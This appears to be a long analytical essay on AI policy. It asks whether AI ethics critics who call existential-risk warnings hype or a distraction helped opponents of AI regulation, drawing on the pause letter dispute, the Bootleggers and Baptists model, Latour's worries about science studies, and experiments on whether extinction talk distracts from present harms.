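# Did AI ethics critics of existential-risk talk help the opponents of AI regulation?

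## The dispute and the people in it

Some scientists and campaigners warn that AI systems more capable than people could slip out of human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. Others warn about harm that AI already does, such as surveillance, deepfakes, biased software that influences prison sentences, the use of artists' work without payment, and the trauma of workers who filter violent text out of chatbots. Both groups want governments to regulate the companies that build AI. But they have quarrelled in public since 2023, because many people in the second group think the talk of extinction is exaggerated and draws attention away from the harms they study.

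A third party, which wants few rules of any kind, dismisses the risk of extinction in much the same words. After OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Donald Trump had made his AI czar, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" ("doomer" is a nickname for people who warn of extinction). Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the notion of imminent artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever people can do) "a distraction". The journalist Garrison Lovely, who quoted both men in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, noted that researchers in "AI ethics" had often dismissed such AI as a scam that distracts from immediate threats. He added that these researchers favour regulation, and that a defeat for the doomers would not give them the opportunity it gave the industry's allies in Washington.

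### What each party wants from the law

Ethics critics are scholars and campaigners who reject or play down claims of catastrophe and want binding rules on the harms AI does now. The best known are Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Bender still rejects such claims, and in May 2026 she told the BBC that company warnings about dangerous AI belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Her university repeated the remark in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The same month, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna, her co-author on the book *The AI Con*, used an episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna 2026), to criticize a panel on existential threat hosted by Senator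 Bernie Sanders, who is himself a critic of the industry.

The AI Now Institute, a policy research body, belongs here too. Its directors, Kak and Myers West, called the US Senate's nine "insight forums" on AI an industry-dominated stalling tactic, and wrote that the resulting proposals were "no substitute for enforceable law". In Europe, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch takes a similar position; Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that large AI firms flood public debate with talk of potential future risks. The demand for law is half of the definition of an ethics critic, so someone who dismisses extinction risk but wants no rules on hiring software is not one.

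Existential-risk advocates hold that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and they want policy to prevent it. Two non-profits, the Future of Life Institute, co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, and the Center for AI Safety, directed by Dan Hendrycks, have organised much of their public campaigning. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, have given the cause scientific credibility. The strictest demand from this side is a ban on superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people. In a statement first issued in 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for such a ban until the public wants superintelligence and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) presents the signatories as a politically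 diverse coalition of scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and actors.

Deregulatory opponents are the companies, investors, lobby groups and officials who resist new binding rules on AI generally. In September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, said of the leading laboratories, "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down." NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports the remarks, in which he argued that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, lobbies on particular bills. It asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, which he signed anyway, and it wants a single national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Such a standard usually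 means preemption, a federal measure that blocks or overrides state AI laws.

Few opponents of AI regulation ask for no law at all. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) recommends "light-touch" legislation instead of the "heavy-handed" kind. Not every large AI company is an opponent, either. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". A company can also support one bill and oppose the next.

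### Rules on models and rules on uses

Existential-risk advocates mostly ask for frontier limits, which are binding duties or restrictions on developing or releasing the most capable AI models. A current example is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It covers only developers who use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, and it deals with risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

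Present-harm regulation covers harms that people have already observed, such as discrimination, surveillance, deepfakes, and harms to labour and privacy. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was a leading American case. Legislators aimed it at discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The FRONTIER Act would not cover a modest program that scores tenants, because such a program falls far below 10^26 operations. The Colorado approach would cover it because of the decision about the tenant, regardless of the model's size.

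Opponents of AI regulation have attacked both kinds. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the Colorado act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". Ethics critics therefore lose as surely as existential-risk advocates do when regulation is weakened across the board, so it is implausible that they set out to help weaken it, though they could still have helped unintentionally.

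Some politicians now want to use the distinction to divide authority over AI between the federal government and the states. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that in November 2026 the National Governors Association proposed that Washington oversee risks of national and international scope while states govern how people use AI in fields they already supervise. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, proposed nearly the same division at a panel, assigning catastrophic risks to the federal government and deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

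### From the 2021 paper to the letters of 2023

The best-known text in the dispute is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, could be too big. A language model learns to predict which word or word fragment comes next. Bender and her co-authors argued that it therefore stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They called such a system a stochastic parrot, and saw a danger in readers supplying the meaning themselves. Models trained on huge, unsorted collections of web pages absorb the prejudices in them and repeat them fluently. Extremists could use the fluent text to recruit. A fluent but wrong translation can also mislead someone who cannot read the original. For example, Israeli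 police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew.

The paper addressed its recommendations more to researchers than to legislators. It advised weighing the environmental and financial cost first, collecting only as much data as researchers could document, and looking for lines of research other than ever larger models. Anyone who followed that advice would have built smaller models more slowly.

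Two years later, a very different group also asked for a halt to scaling. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It warned of "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber and replace people. It also asked for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, liability for harm, and watermarks to tell synthetic media from real. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. The stochastic parrots paper was the first work listed in its footnote on the risks of AI.

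The paper's writers objected to the citation. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that the letter's priorities benefit the institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. On 31 March the four published a joint reply through DAIR (2023). They accused the institute of "fearmongering and AI hype" in the service of longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the distant future. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology and said the letter had left out exploited workers and mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

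They also asked regulators to ensure that people always know when they are looking at synthetic media, and to make companies document and disclose their training data and model architectures and answer for what their products put out. They wanted the law to prevent exploitative labour practices, and they wanted the people most affected by AI systems, among them migrants, artists and gig workers, to have a say in it. These requests for more regulation appeared in the same text as the charge of hype. A duty to disclose training data and architecture would also bind the builders of the largest models, so it overlaps with frontier limits. Bender and her co-authors objected to the institute's reasons and priorities, but they did not defend the companies' freedom to train what they liked, and they wrote that regulation must shape corporate choices.

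Readers could repeat the reply's criticism of fearmongering without its call for regulation. Techdirt's *It’s Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking About What Could Go*, a post on a technology-policy blog, quoted the passage on fearmongering and left out the paragraph calling for regulation. The blogger then warned that doom talk would produce rules that hand AI to a few "elite" firms. He did regard biased algorithms as a serious problem, so the post is hardly an attack on all regulation.

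In May 2023 the other side issued a new statement, one sentence long. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that leading scientists wanted "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to rank with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, among them Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Bengio and the head of Anthropic also signed. The statement names no law. In the press release the Center also called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel, and Hendrycks spoke of misinformation and malicious use. But to ethics critics, the chief executives' signatures seemed to confirm that the industry was happy to discuss extinction.

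### The technical sceptics

Technical sceptics, a separate group from the ethics critics, are AI scientists who doubt on technical grounds that AI will cause a catastrophe. The most prominent are Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team. LeCun's name appeared falsely on the pause letter. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* repeats a report that his signature was one of several fakes, along with Xi Jinping's.

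The sceptics are easily confused with the ethics critics because both question what language models can do, but their politics can differ. The claim that today's methods will not produce an uncontrollable machine has no bearing on hiring software, and a person can accept it while opposing every proposed AI law. When a lobbyist or a governor cites eminent computer scientists who think the danger is remote, they are relying on the authority of LeCun or Ng, and attributing that to Bender or Gebru would overstate the ethics critics' influence. In a dispute such as the one over SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on the most capable models, the answer to whether the ethics critics helped the opponents of regulation can depend on this distinction.

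### How separate the two research communities are

Ethics and safety researchers who worked together might be expected to know what each group was asking of legislators. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how often the two groups collaborate. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard papers whose main topic was neither. That left 6,442 papers. Those that matched only safety terms counted as pure safety (44.6%), those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics (45.9%), and the rest as mixed (9.5%). They labeled authors on the same principle, then drew a network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers, linking co-authors.

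Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. If researchers who had published on only one of the two subjects paired up at random, about half of their collaborations would do so, so the preference for their own side is strong. But 51% of the people in the network have published on both subjects, and the 83.1% figure seems to leave them out. Roytburg and Miller put the share of same-side collaborations at 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, and combining those shares gives exactly 83.1% only if one ignores every collaboration with someone who has published on both.

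Their other measures support the same conclusion, but more weakly. A chain of at most five co-author links connects 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected this way, so some of the apparent gap between the two sides reflects sparse collaboration within ethics. The best-connected 1% of authors are on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two sides, but they are still on 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so the reliance on a few authors mostly reflects the structure of the whole network.

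The labels are also broader than the parties to the political dispute. Many engineers who work on "robustness" and "interpretability", which count as safety topics, have no view on extinction, and a scholar of algorithmic bias may never have criticised the pause letter. Co-authorship also doesn't show who lobbied whom. It shows only that specialists on the two sides seldom write together, and nobody should assume that they coordinated their legislative campaigns or even followed each other's.

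Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to dividing the debate into two camps. In the stereotypes they describe, the "Ethics" camp cares about social harm and dismisses the hype, while the "Alignment" camp cares about extinction and treats it as an engineering problem. Real people hold overlapping views, disagree with their own side and often fit neither description, and open-source developers, security professionals and people outside the rich countries have concerns of their own. Bristow and her colleagues do accept that there is one deep disagreement. Alignment people think uncontrollable AI agents will eventually be possible, while Ethics people think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future, so they disagree about which regulation is proportionate. Both sides still distrust the companies and support many of the same policy proposals.

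Their objection is a good reason to sort people by what they argued and what laws they asked for, rather than by academic field. Bristow and her colleagues also warned that the us-against-them picture could end in "regulatory deadlocks", which would suit only those who want no new rules. Did the ethics critics, by calling warnings of AI catastrophe hype or a distraction, make it easier for opponents of regulation to stop or weaken AI laws?

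## What it would mean to have helped the opponents

People who say that the ethics critics helped the industry can mean quite different things. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, an article in an AI policy newsletter by a member of the safety community, blames the quarrel itself. While the two camps bicker, the writer argues, technology companies lobby against any rules at all. The writer also suspects that Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, had a tactical reason for preferring "current problems" to "speculative future risks", namely to keep the supporters of regulation fighting each other. A harsher version of the charge is that the critics gave the industry arguments that defeated laws. That version has four premises:

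1. Ethics critics argued in public that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that it is hype, that it helps large companies capture regulation, or that limits on models are the wrong tool.
2. Opponents of frontier limits used the same arguments.
3. Their use of the arguments owed something to the critics.
4. It affected a decision, such as a vote, a veto or the wording of an international declaration.

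Few people would deny that the critics made such arguments, and Sriram Krishnan's remark about a distraction shows an opponent using at least one of them. It is much harder to show that opponents took the arguments from the critics and that the arguments affected a decision. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the critics' own claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms. It breaks the claim into supposed effects, such as more hype and investment, or technology executives dominating policy debates, and considers whether each effect exists and whether extinction talk caused it. The claim that the ethics critics helped the opponents should be tested in the same way.

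### Four senses of "helped"

In the weakest sense, resemblance, the critics helped if opponents of regulation merely say the same thing. Two quotations with the same meaning are enough to establish this, though reading further can refute it. A critic who calls extinction talk a distraction from biased hiring software, and wants a law on hiring software, has not made the same argument as an official who wants no law on extinction risk or hiring software. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2017), in *STS as science or politics?*, made a claim of about this strength in a dispute over whether scholars who study science had encouraged "post-truth" politics. They saw a "clear resonance" between the scholarship and the politics, whether or not one had influenced the other. But resonance is weak evidence of influence. Yann LeCun, or a bad experience with a chatbot, could have given a White House adviser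 the idea that AGI is remote.

A stronger sense is supply, meaning that the critics gave opponents words or authority. Evidence for it is what this report calls uptake, the documented use of a critic's argument by someone else. The opponent must have used the argument after the critic published it. A shared unusual phrase makes borrowing more likely, and a citation by name nearly proves it. The best evidence is a citation in a document addressed to someone with power over the decision, such as Representative Zoe Lofgren's letter against SB 1047. Supply fails if the opponent was already making the argument or credited it to somebody else. A missing citation is weaker evidence against supply, since lobbyists rarely use footnotes and can borrow a critic's words without naming the critic. They can't borrow authority that way, because a legislator who has never heard of Timnit Gebru will not be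 influenced by her agreement unless someone mentions it.

The critics could also have helped opponents by keeping the supporters of regulation from acting together, even if no opponent ever quoted them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that the split between ethics and safety increasingly shapes which risks governments and firms prioritise or sideline. To show that the split also prevented a law from passing, one would look for an organisation that stayed out of a campaign because of it, or an opponent who gave the disagreement as a reason to wait.

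Diplomats have used disagreement in this way. *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (Bloomfield, 2016) describes a 2007 dispute over Darfur. Western states wanted the UN Security Council to apply the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states may have to step in when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. China replied that states still understood the concept differently, and that the Council should not invoke it while the General Assembly looked for a broad consensus.

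According to the Transformer article, the AI ethics and existential-risk communities both backed the EU AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is evidence against a division between them. Even if a quarrel between them did cause a bill to fail, someone would still have to show why the ethics critics were more to blame than the existential-risk advocates.

In the strongest sense, the critics helped the opponents if the decision would have gone the other way without them. The decision-maker's stated reason is the first evidence to check, though an official who kills a bill to please donors will usually give a more respectable reason. It also matters how close the decision was and what other pressures favored the same result. Transformer cites a Politico report that companies were spending "tens of millions of dollars" to block strict safety rules on advanced AI, and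 a Corporate Europe Observatory investigation which found that two-thirds of the meetings on AI with members of the European Parliament in 2023 were with industry and trade associations. If that pressure would have been enough without the critics, they didn't change the outcome, even if lobbyists quoted them at every meeting. They are also unlikely to have changed it if the official had decided before hearing their argument, or gave an unrelated reason that fits the rest of his record. Since nobody can rerun a veto without the critics, evidence can show at most that they probably made the difference.

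### Good faith and true arguments

None of these senses requires that the critics meant to help. In late 2023 TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* drew the same distinction for the other side, saying that people who warn of extinction might have reached their conclusions in good faith but that others with different intentions were exploiting them. Proving intent would take evidence such as coordination with a trade group or a stated wish to see all AI laws fail. In a middle case, a critic learns that lobbyists are quoting her against a law she would have liked, and she repeats the quoted sentence without mentioning the law. She still doesn't intend to help them, but she now knows that she may, and she is more responsible than she was the first time.

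Being useful to opponents also doesn't make an argument wrong. If company executives do exaggerate what their models can do, a scholar who points this out is right, however a lobbyist uses the remark. A mistaken argument, meanwhile, may have no influence on anyone. A critic should withdraw a mistaken argument, but if a true one is being exploited, the sensible response is to keep making it and to state the law she wants each time. Even that offers limited protection, as the Techdirt blogger showed when he quoted the reply to the pause letter without its demands for regulation.

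Helping the opponents, in any of the four senses, may or may not have done harm. A critic who helped defeat a useless or badly drafted bill on frontier models did the public a service, and many ethics critics would describe their opposition that way.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The most popular model of an unlikely alliance over regulation comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. When he began reviewing proposed regulations for a federal council in 1976, he expected companies to welcome his attacks on costly rules, but some feared he would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains their fear using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close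 for the day. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. Yandle's general point was that a well-designed rule can protect an industry from competition while citizens think it only serves the public interest.

Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers are only a partial match for ethics critics and technology companies in the fight against frontier limits. Critics supply a public-spirited reason and companies benefit, but Yandle's Baptists got the law they wanted. When a frontier bill dies and nothing replaces it, an investor who wants no rules is satisfied, while a scholar who wants rules on surveillance and hiring software has gained nothing. She resembles a Baptist only on a particular bill that she wanted to fail.

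Yandle also wrote about the demand for regulation, whereas the charge against the ethics critics is about blocking it. His reasoning can be extended to that too. He observed that regulation relieves some people and burdens others. Removing it does the opposite, and the people who gain from removal could also look for moral allies. In *Bootleggers & Baptists*, Dudley (2018), another economist with experience in several administrations, applied the theory to the deregulatory climate of the first Trump presidency. She found that the phenomenon is universal, but that the winning moral arguments vary dramatically between administrations. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his idea a "perhaps novel but crude theory".

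The original version fits the reverse charge better. Existential-risk advocates want binding rules on the largest models, and a company that can afford to comply might want them too, to keep smaller rivals out. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used Yandle's model to make that accusation in 2023. Whichever side is accused, the model is useful mainly as a reminder to ask who got what they wanted. It is not evidence that one party influenced the other, because Baptists and bootleggers can support the same law without meeting.

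### Latour and the climate deniers

A closer precedent is the French sociologist Bruno Latour's worry about his own work. Latour helped to found science studies, which examines how scientists come to accept a claim as fact. *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (Latour, 2004) describes a newspaper editorial about Frank Luntz, a Republican strategist who thought that the scientific debate on global warming was closing against his party and advised it to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". The phrase alarmed Latour because he too had spent years showing the lack of certainty in the making of facts. He had meant to free the public from facts accepted too early, but he now feared that "dangerous extremists" were using the same kind of argument against evidence that could save lives.

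Latour compared the critics' arguments to weapons smuggled across a border to the wrong party. He wrote that conspiracy theories were an absurd distortion of social critique, but "these are our weapons nonetheless". He did not recant, but he said scholars had to re-examine their methods because history had changed. He also admitted one real mistake, which was to criticise facts only by moving away from them, towards the conditions that produced them. He had therefore already distinguished having one's arguments exploited from being simply wrong.

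By the tests above, Latour established a resemblance but lacked evidence that science studies had supplied Luntz's arguments. He said he had "not exactly facts" but tiny cues and nagging doubts. Neither the advice he quoted from Luntz nor the Wall Street Journal editorial he took as a sign of Luntz's success refers to science studies.

Other scholars in science studies later attacked the idea that the field had armed anyone. Jasanoff and Simmet (2017), in *No funeral bells*, name Latour among those who revived the accusation, and they reject it partly on historical grounds. American businesses already distrusted the government's claims to expertise during the New Deal of the 1930s. Their activism led to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which provided for judicial review of agency decisions. In the following decades, interests of every kind used the act to contest official facts in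 court. The tobacco industry is an even closer parallel to Luntz. Kayser-Bril dates its tactic to a meeting of cigarette executives at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953, where they decided to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the findings on smoking directly. The sociologist David Bloor's *Knowledge and Social Imagery*, which set out an influential programme for studying science, did not appear until 1976. The corporate tactic of casting doubt on science therefore cannot have originated in science studies, although scholars might still have made it more respectable later.

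*STS, symmetry and post-truth* (Lynch, 2017) replies to Collins and others rather than to Latour, but it is relevant to the same worry. Bloor had proposed "symmetry", the rule that a sociologist should explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. Lynch points out that someone who follows this rule can still believe that the true ones are true, so a person who concludes from it that global warming is doubtful has misunderstood it. This means the scholars didn't argue for denial, but they may still have helped it, because a misunderstood argument can be just as useful to a strategist. Lynch makes a stronger point when he calls it "the height of hubris" to suppose that his field gave rise to the rhetoric of manufactured controversy. He asks whether any causal chain leads from the field to the tactics of climate sceptics, and nobody in the exchange had produced one.

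It is easier to imagine how the ethics critics of AI could have helped the opponents of regulation than how Latour's colleagues could have helped Luntz. Science studies is abstract, and a strategist would have had to translate it before using it, whereas Bender and Gebru spoke about AI in plain English to reporters and regulators, so a lobbyist could quote them without distorting what they said. But Luntz wanted to keep a debate open when he knew that it was closing, and scientists have reached no comparable agreement that AI threatens humanity with extinction. A scholar who doubts that threat is therefore not attacking a settled finding, and a politician who repeats the doubt is not necessarily manufacturing it.

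### Blocking a rule or proposing another one

Whether the ethics critics belong on the side of the resisters depends on which rule is in dispute. Bloomfield's work on international norms, the shared standards for how states and other actors ought to behave, places the roles in a dispute on a spectrum. "Entrepreneurs" promote a new norm. "Competitor entrepreneurs" come from much the same community as the entrepreneurs and agree that something must change, but want a norm with different content. "Creative resisters" defend the existing order while conceding some minimal change, and "antipreneurs" defend it without concessions.

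Opponents of regulation who want no new rules are antipreneurs, and those who offer "light-touch" legislation to avoid heavier rules resemble creative resisters. Most ethics critics look like competitor entrepreneurs if the norm is that governments should bind AI companies by law. A clear case is *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, an AlgorithmWatch position paper in which Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but want the debate to concentrate on accountability, not on AGI and "longtermist abstractions". Roytburg and Miller also find that the ethics and safety communities share a critique of unconstrained AI, although safety researchers treat the problem as one of control and ethics researchers as one of justice.

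The answer changes if the norm is narrower, such as one requiring developers of the most capable models to guard against catastrophe. Somebody who thinks the catastrophe is a fantasy sees no need for that norm. Bloomfield notes that an antipreneur's simplest move is to dismiss the entrepreneurs' claims as "alarmist", and an ethics critic who speaks of fearmongering is doing the same. She resists this norm while promoting another, but she still isn't an antipreneur by his definition, because she wants to overturn the existing order rather than defend it.

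But her resistance may count for more than her promotion. Bloomfield argues that defenders of an entrenched order often have built-in advantages, such as vetoes and supermajority requirements, and that delay is often enough for them. Similarly, a new AI law has to get through committees, floor votes and usually an executive's signature, and its opponents need to win at only one of these stages. So if ethics critics put equal effort into criticising frontier limits and demanding rules on present harms, the criticism could have the larger effect.

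The advantage passes to a rule's supporters once the rule exists. In Bloomfield's main example, Japan was defending the established practice of whaling until the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium in 1982. Japan's opinion of whaling has not changed, but since the vote it has been the challenger, and the voting rules have favored its opponents. State AI laws put their supporters in a similar position. When companies ask Congress to override state laws on both discrimination and frontier models, the companies need a majority, and ethics critics and existential-risk advocates have the same status quo to defend.

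## The claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is older than ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, connect it with a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, and experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made the same complaint about superintelligence stories. But it became a standard reply to existential-risk advocates only after the open letters of spring 2023. On 2 June that year, *The Atlantic* quoted Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, who spoke of "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that served to "hijack attention around what is the problem that regulation needs to solve". A *Nature* editorial the same month, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking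 about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Loi and colleagues made the argument again in AlgorithmWatch's 2025 position paper, writing that treating speculative disasters as if one could calculate them "redirects attention and resources away from AI's concrete harms today toward imagined catastrophes tomorrow". In September 2026 the science writer Philip Ball made the claim in a headline, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). The same week, Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a constant focus on the end of the world had made AI's existing harms worse.

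Company executives have also used the argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* lists both Timnit Gebru and Meta's Nick Clegg among the people who make it, and also mentions Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere. An official who calls extinction talk a distraction could therefore have taken the idea from an executive as easily as from an ethics critic.

### What would have to be true

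Few people would dispute that attention is limited or that talk of extinction draws some of it. But for the distraction argument to hold, that attention must be drawn away from present harms, rather than from unrelated topics such as inflation or football, and protection against those harms must weaken as a result.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, explains why it is uncertain whether attention to AI safety comes at the expense of AI ethics. If total attention to the two fields is fixed, any attention that safety gains is lost to ethics. But alarm about extinction could also make people more interested in the consequences of AI generally, which would increase the total. Ethics gains attention if the total grows by more than attention to safety does. Häggström thinks only evidence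 can settle which happens, and that critics who are certain of the answer have spoken too early.

Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms may also depend on which resource is limited. People can worry about both, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice, and a committee that uses its only free afternoon for a hearing on bioweapons can't hold one on hiring software. Evidence about public attention therefore isn't enough to show what happens to press coverage, research money or lawmakers' time.

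### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people, recruited through the survey recruitment service Prolific and balanced for ideology and gender. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

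In each study, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with the opening text of its article. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

The participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated AI's "capability" to bring each about, which mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter. In Study 2, they instead rated each outcome's likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened, and in Study 3 they gave all three ratings. The table gives the estimated effect of the extinction headlines. Researchers usually treat an effect as more than chance if its adjusted p-value is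 below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
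| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If the extinction headlines had distracted people, ratings of immediate harm should have dropped, but six of the seven estimates were increases. Only the increase in Study 1 is clearly more than chance. The seventh estimate, a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, narrowly missed statistical significance. Study 3 tested the same question with more people, who each rated every statement instead of one per category, and found a small rise. The unadjusted p-value for that rise, 0.45, implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Participants in every Study 3 group also rated immediate harms as more likely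 than existential ones.

The article's title claims slightly more than its mixed results support. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", which fits those results better.

The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines, not of years of coverage. Participants could give extinction and biased hiring software the same high rating, but a legislator with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study legislators, so their results are weak evidence about how a parliament sets its agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, likewise treats the study as evidence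 against distraction in individuals, but not in institutions that allocate funding, expertise and regulatory effort. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

Häggström mentions an earlier experiment by Friedrich (2023), in which people who first read about AI safety concerns were more willing to support action on AI ethics problems. He and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* also rely on a December 2023 analysis posted on a forum of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as an existential risk. The analyst worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the side concerned about existential risk. The analysis used evidence from searches, social media followers, funding, policy and a parallel with environmentalism.

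The analyst used Google data to estimate how a rise in searches about existential risk affected searches for 14 other topics, allowing for general interest in AI. Ten of the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much searches usually vary), searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1. The analyst named only copyright as a possible exception to the reassuring pattern, but the margin of error for "AI ethics" also excludes zero. In the raw data, searches for both copyright and "AI ethics" rose after the spring of 2023. The estimates rely on the assumption that no unmeasured event affected both searches about existential risk and searches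 for the other topics, which the analyst conceded is untrue.

Several critics, among them Bender and Whittaker, also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of extinction coverage. But a public dispute draws attention to everyone involved, and someone who looks up Bender because she attacked the pause letter may never read about biased software. The faster growth is therefore weak evidence that the public was paying attention to present harms.

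### Press coverage, research money and lawmakers' time

Press coverage is the part of the argument with the least evidence on either side. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines which found that alarmist coverage of AI often matched existential-risk themes. That research doesn't show what newspapers would have printed without the talk of extinction. To show displacement, someone would have to compare the share of AI coverage devoted to present harms before and after spring 2023.

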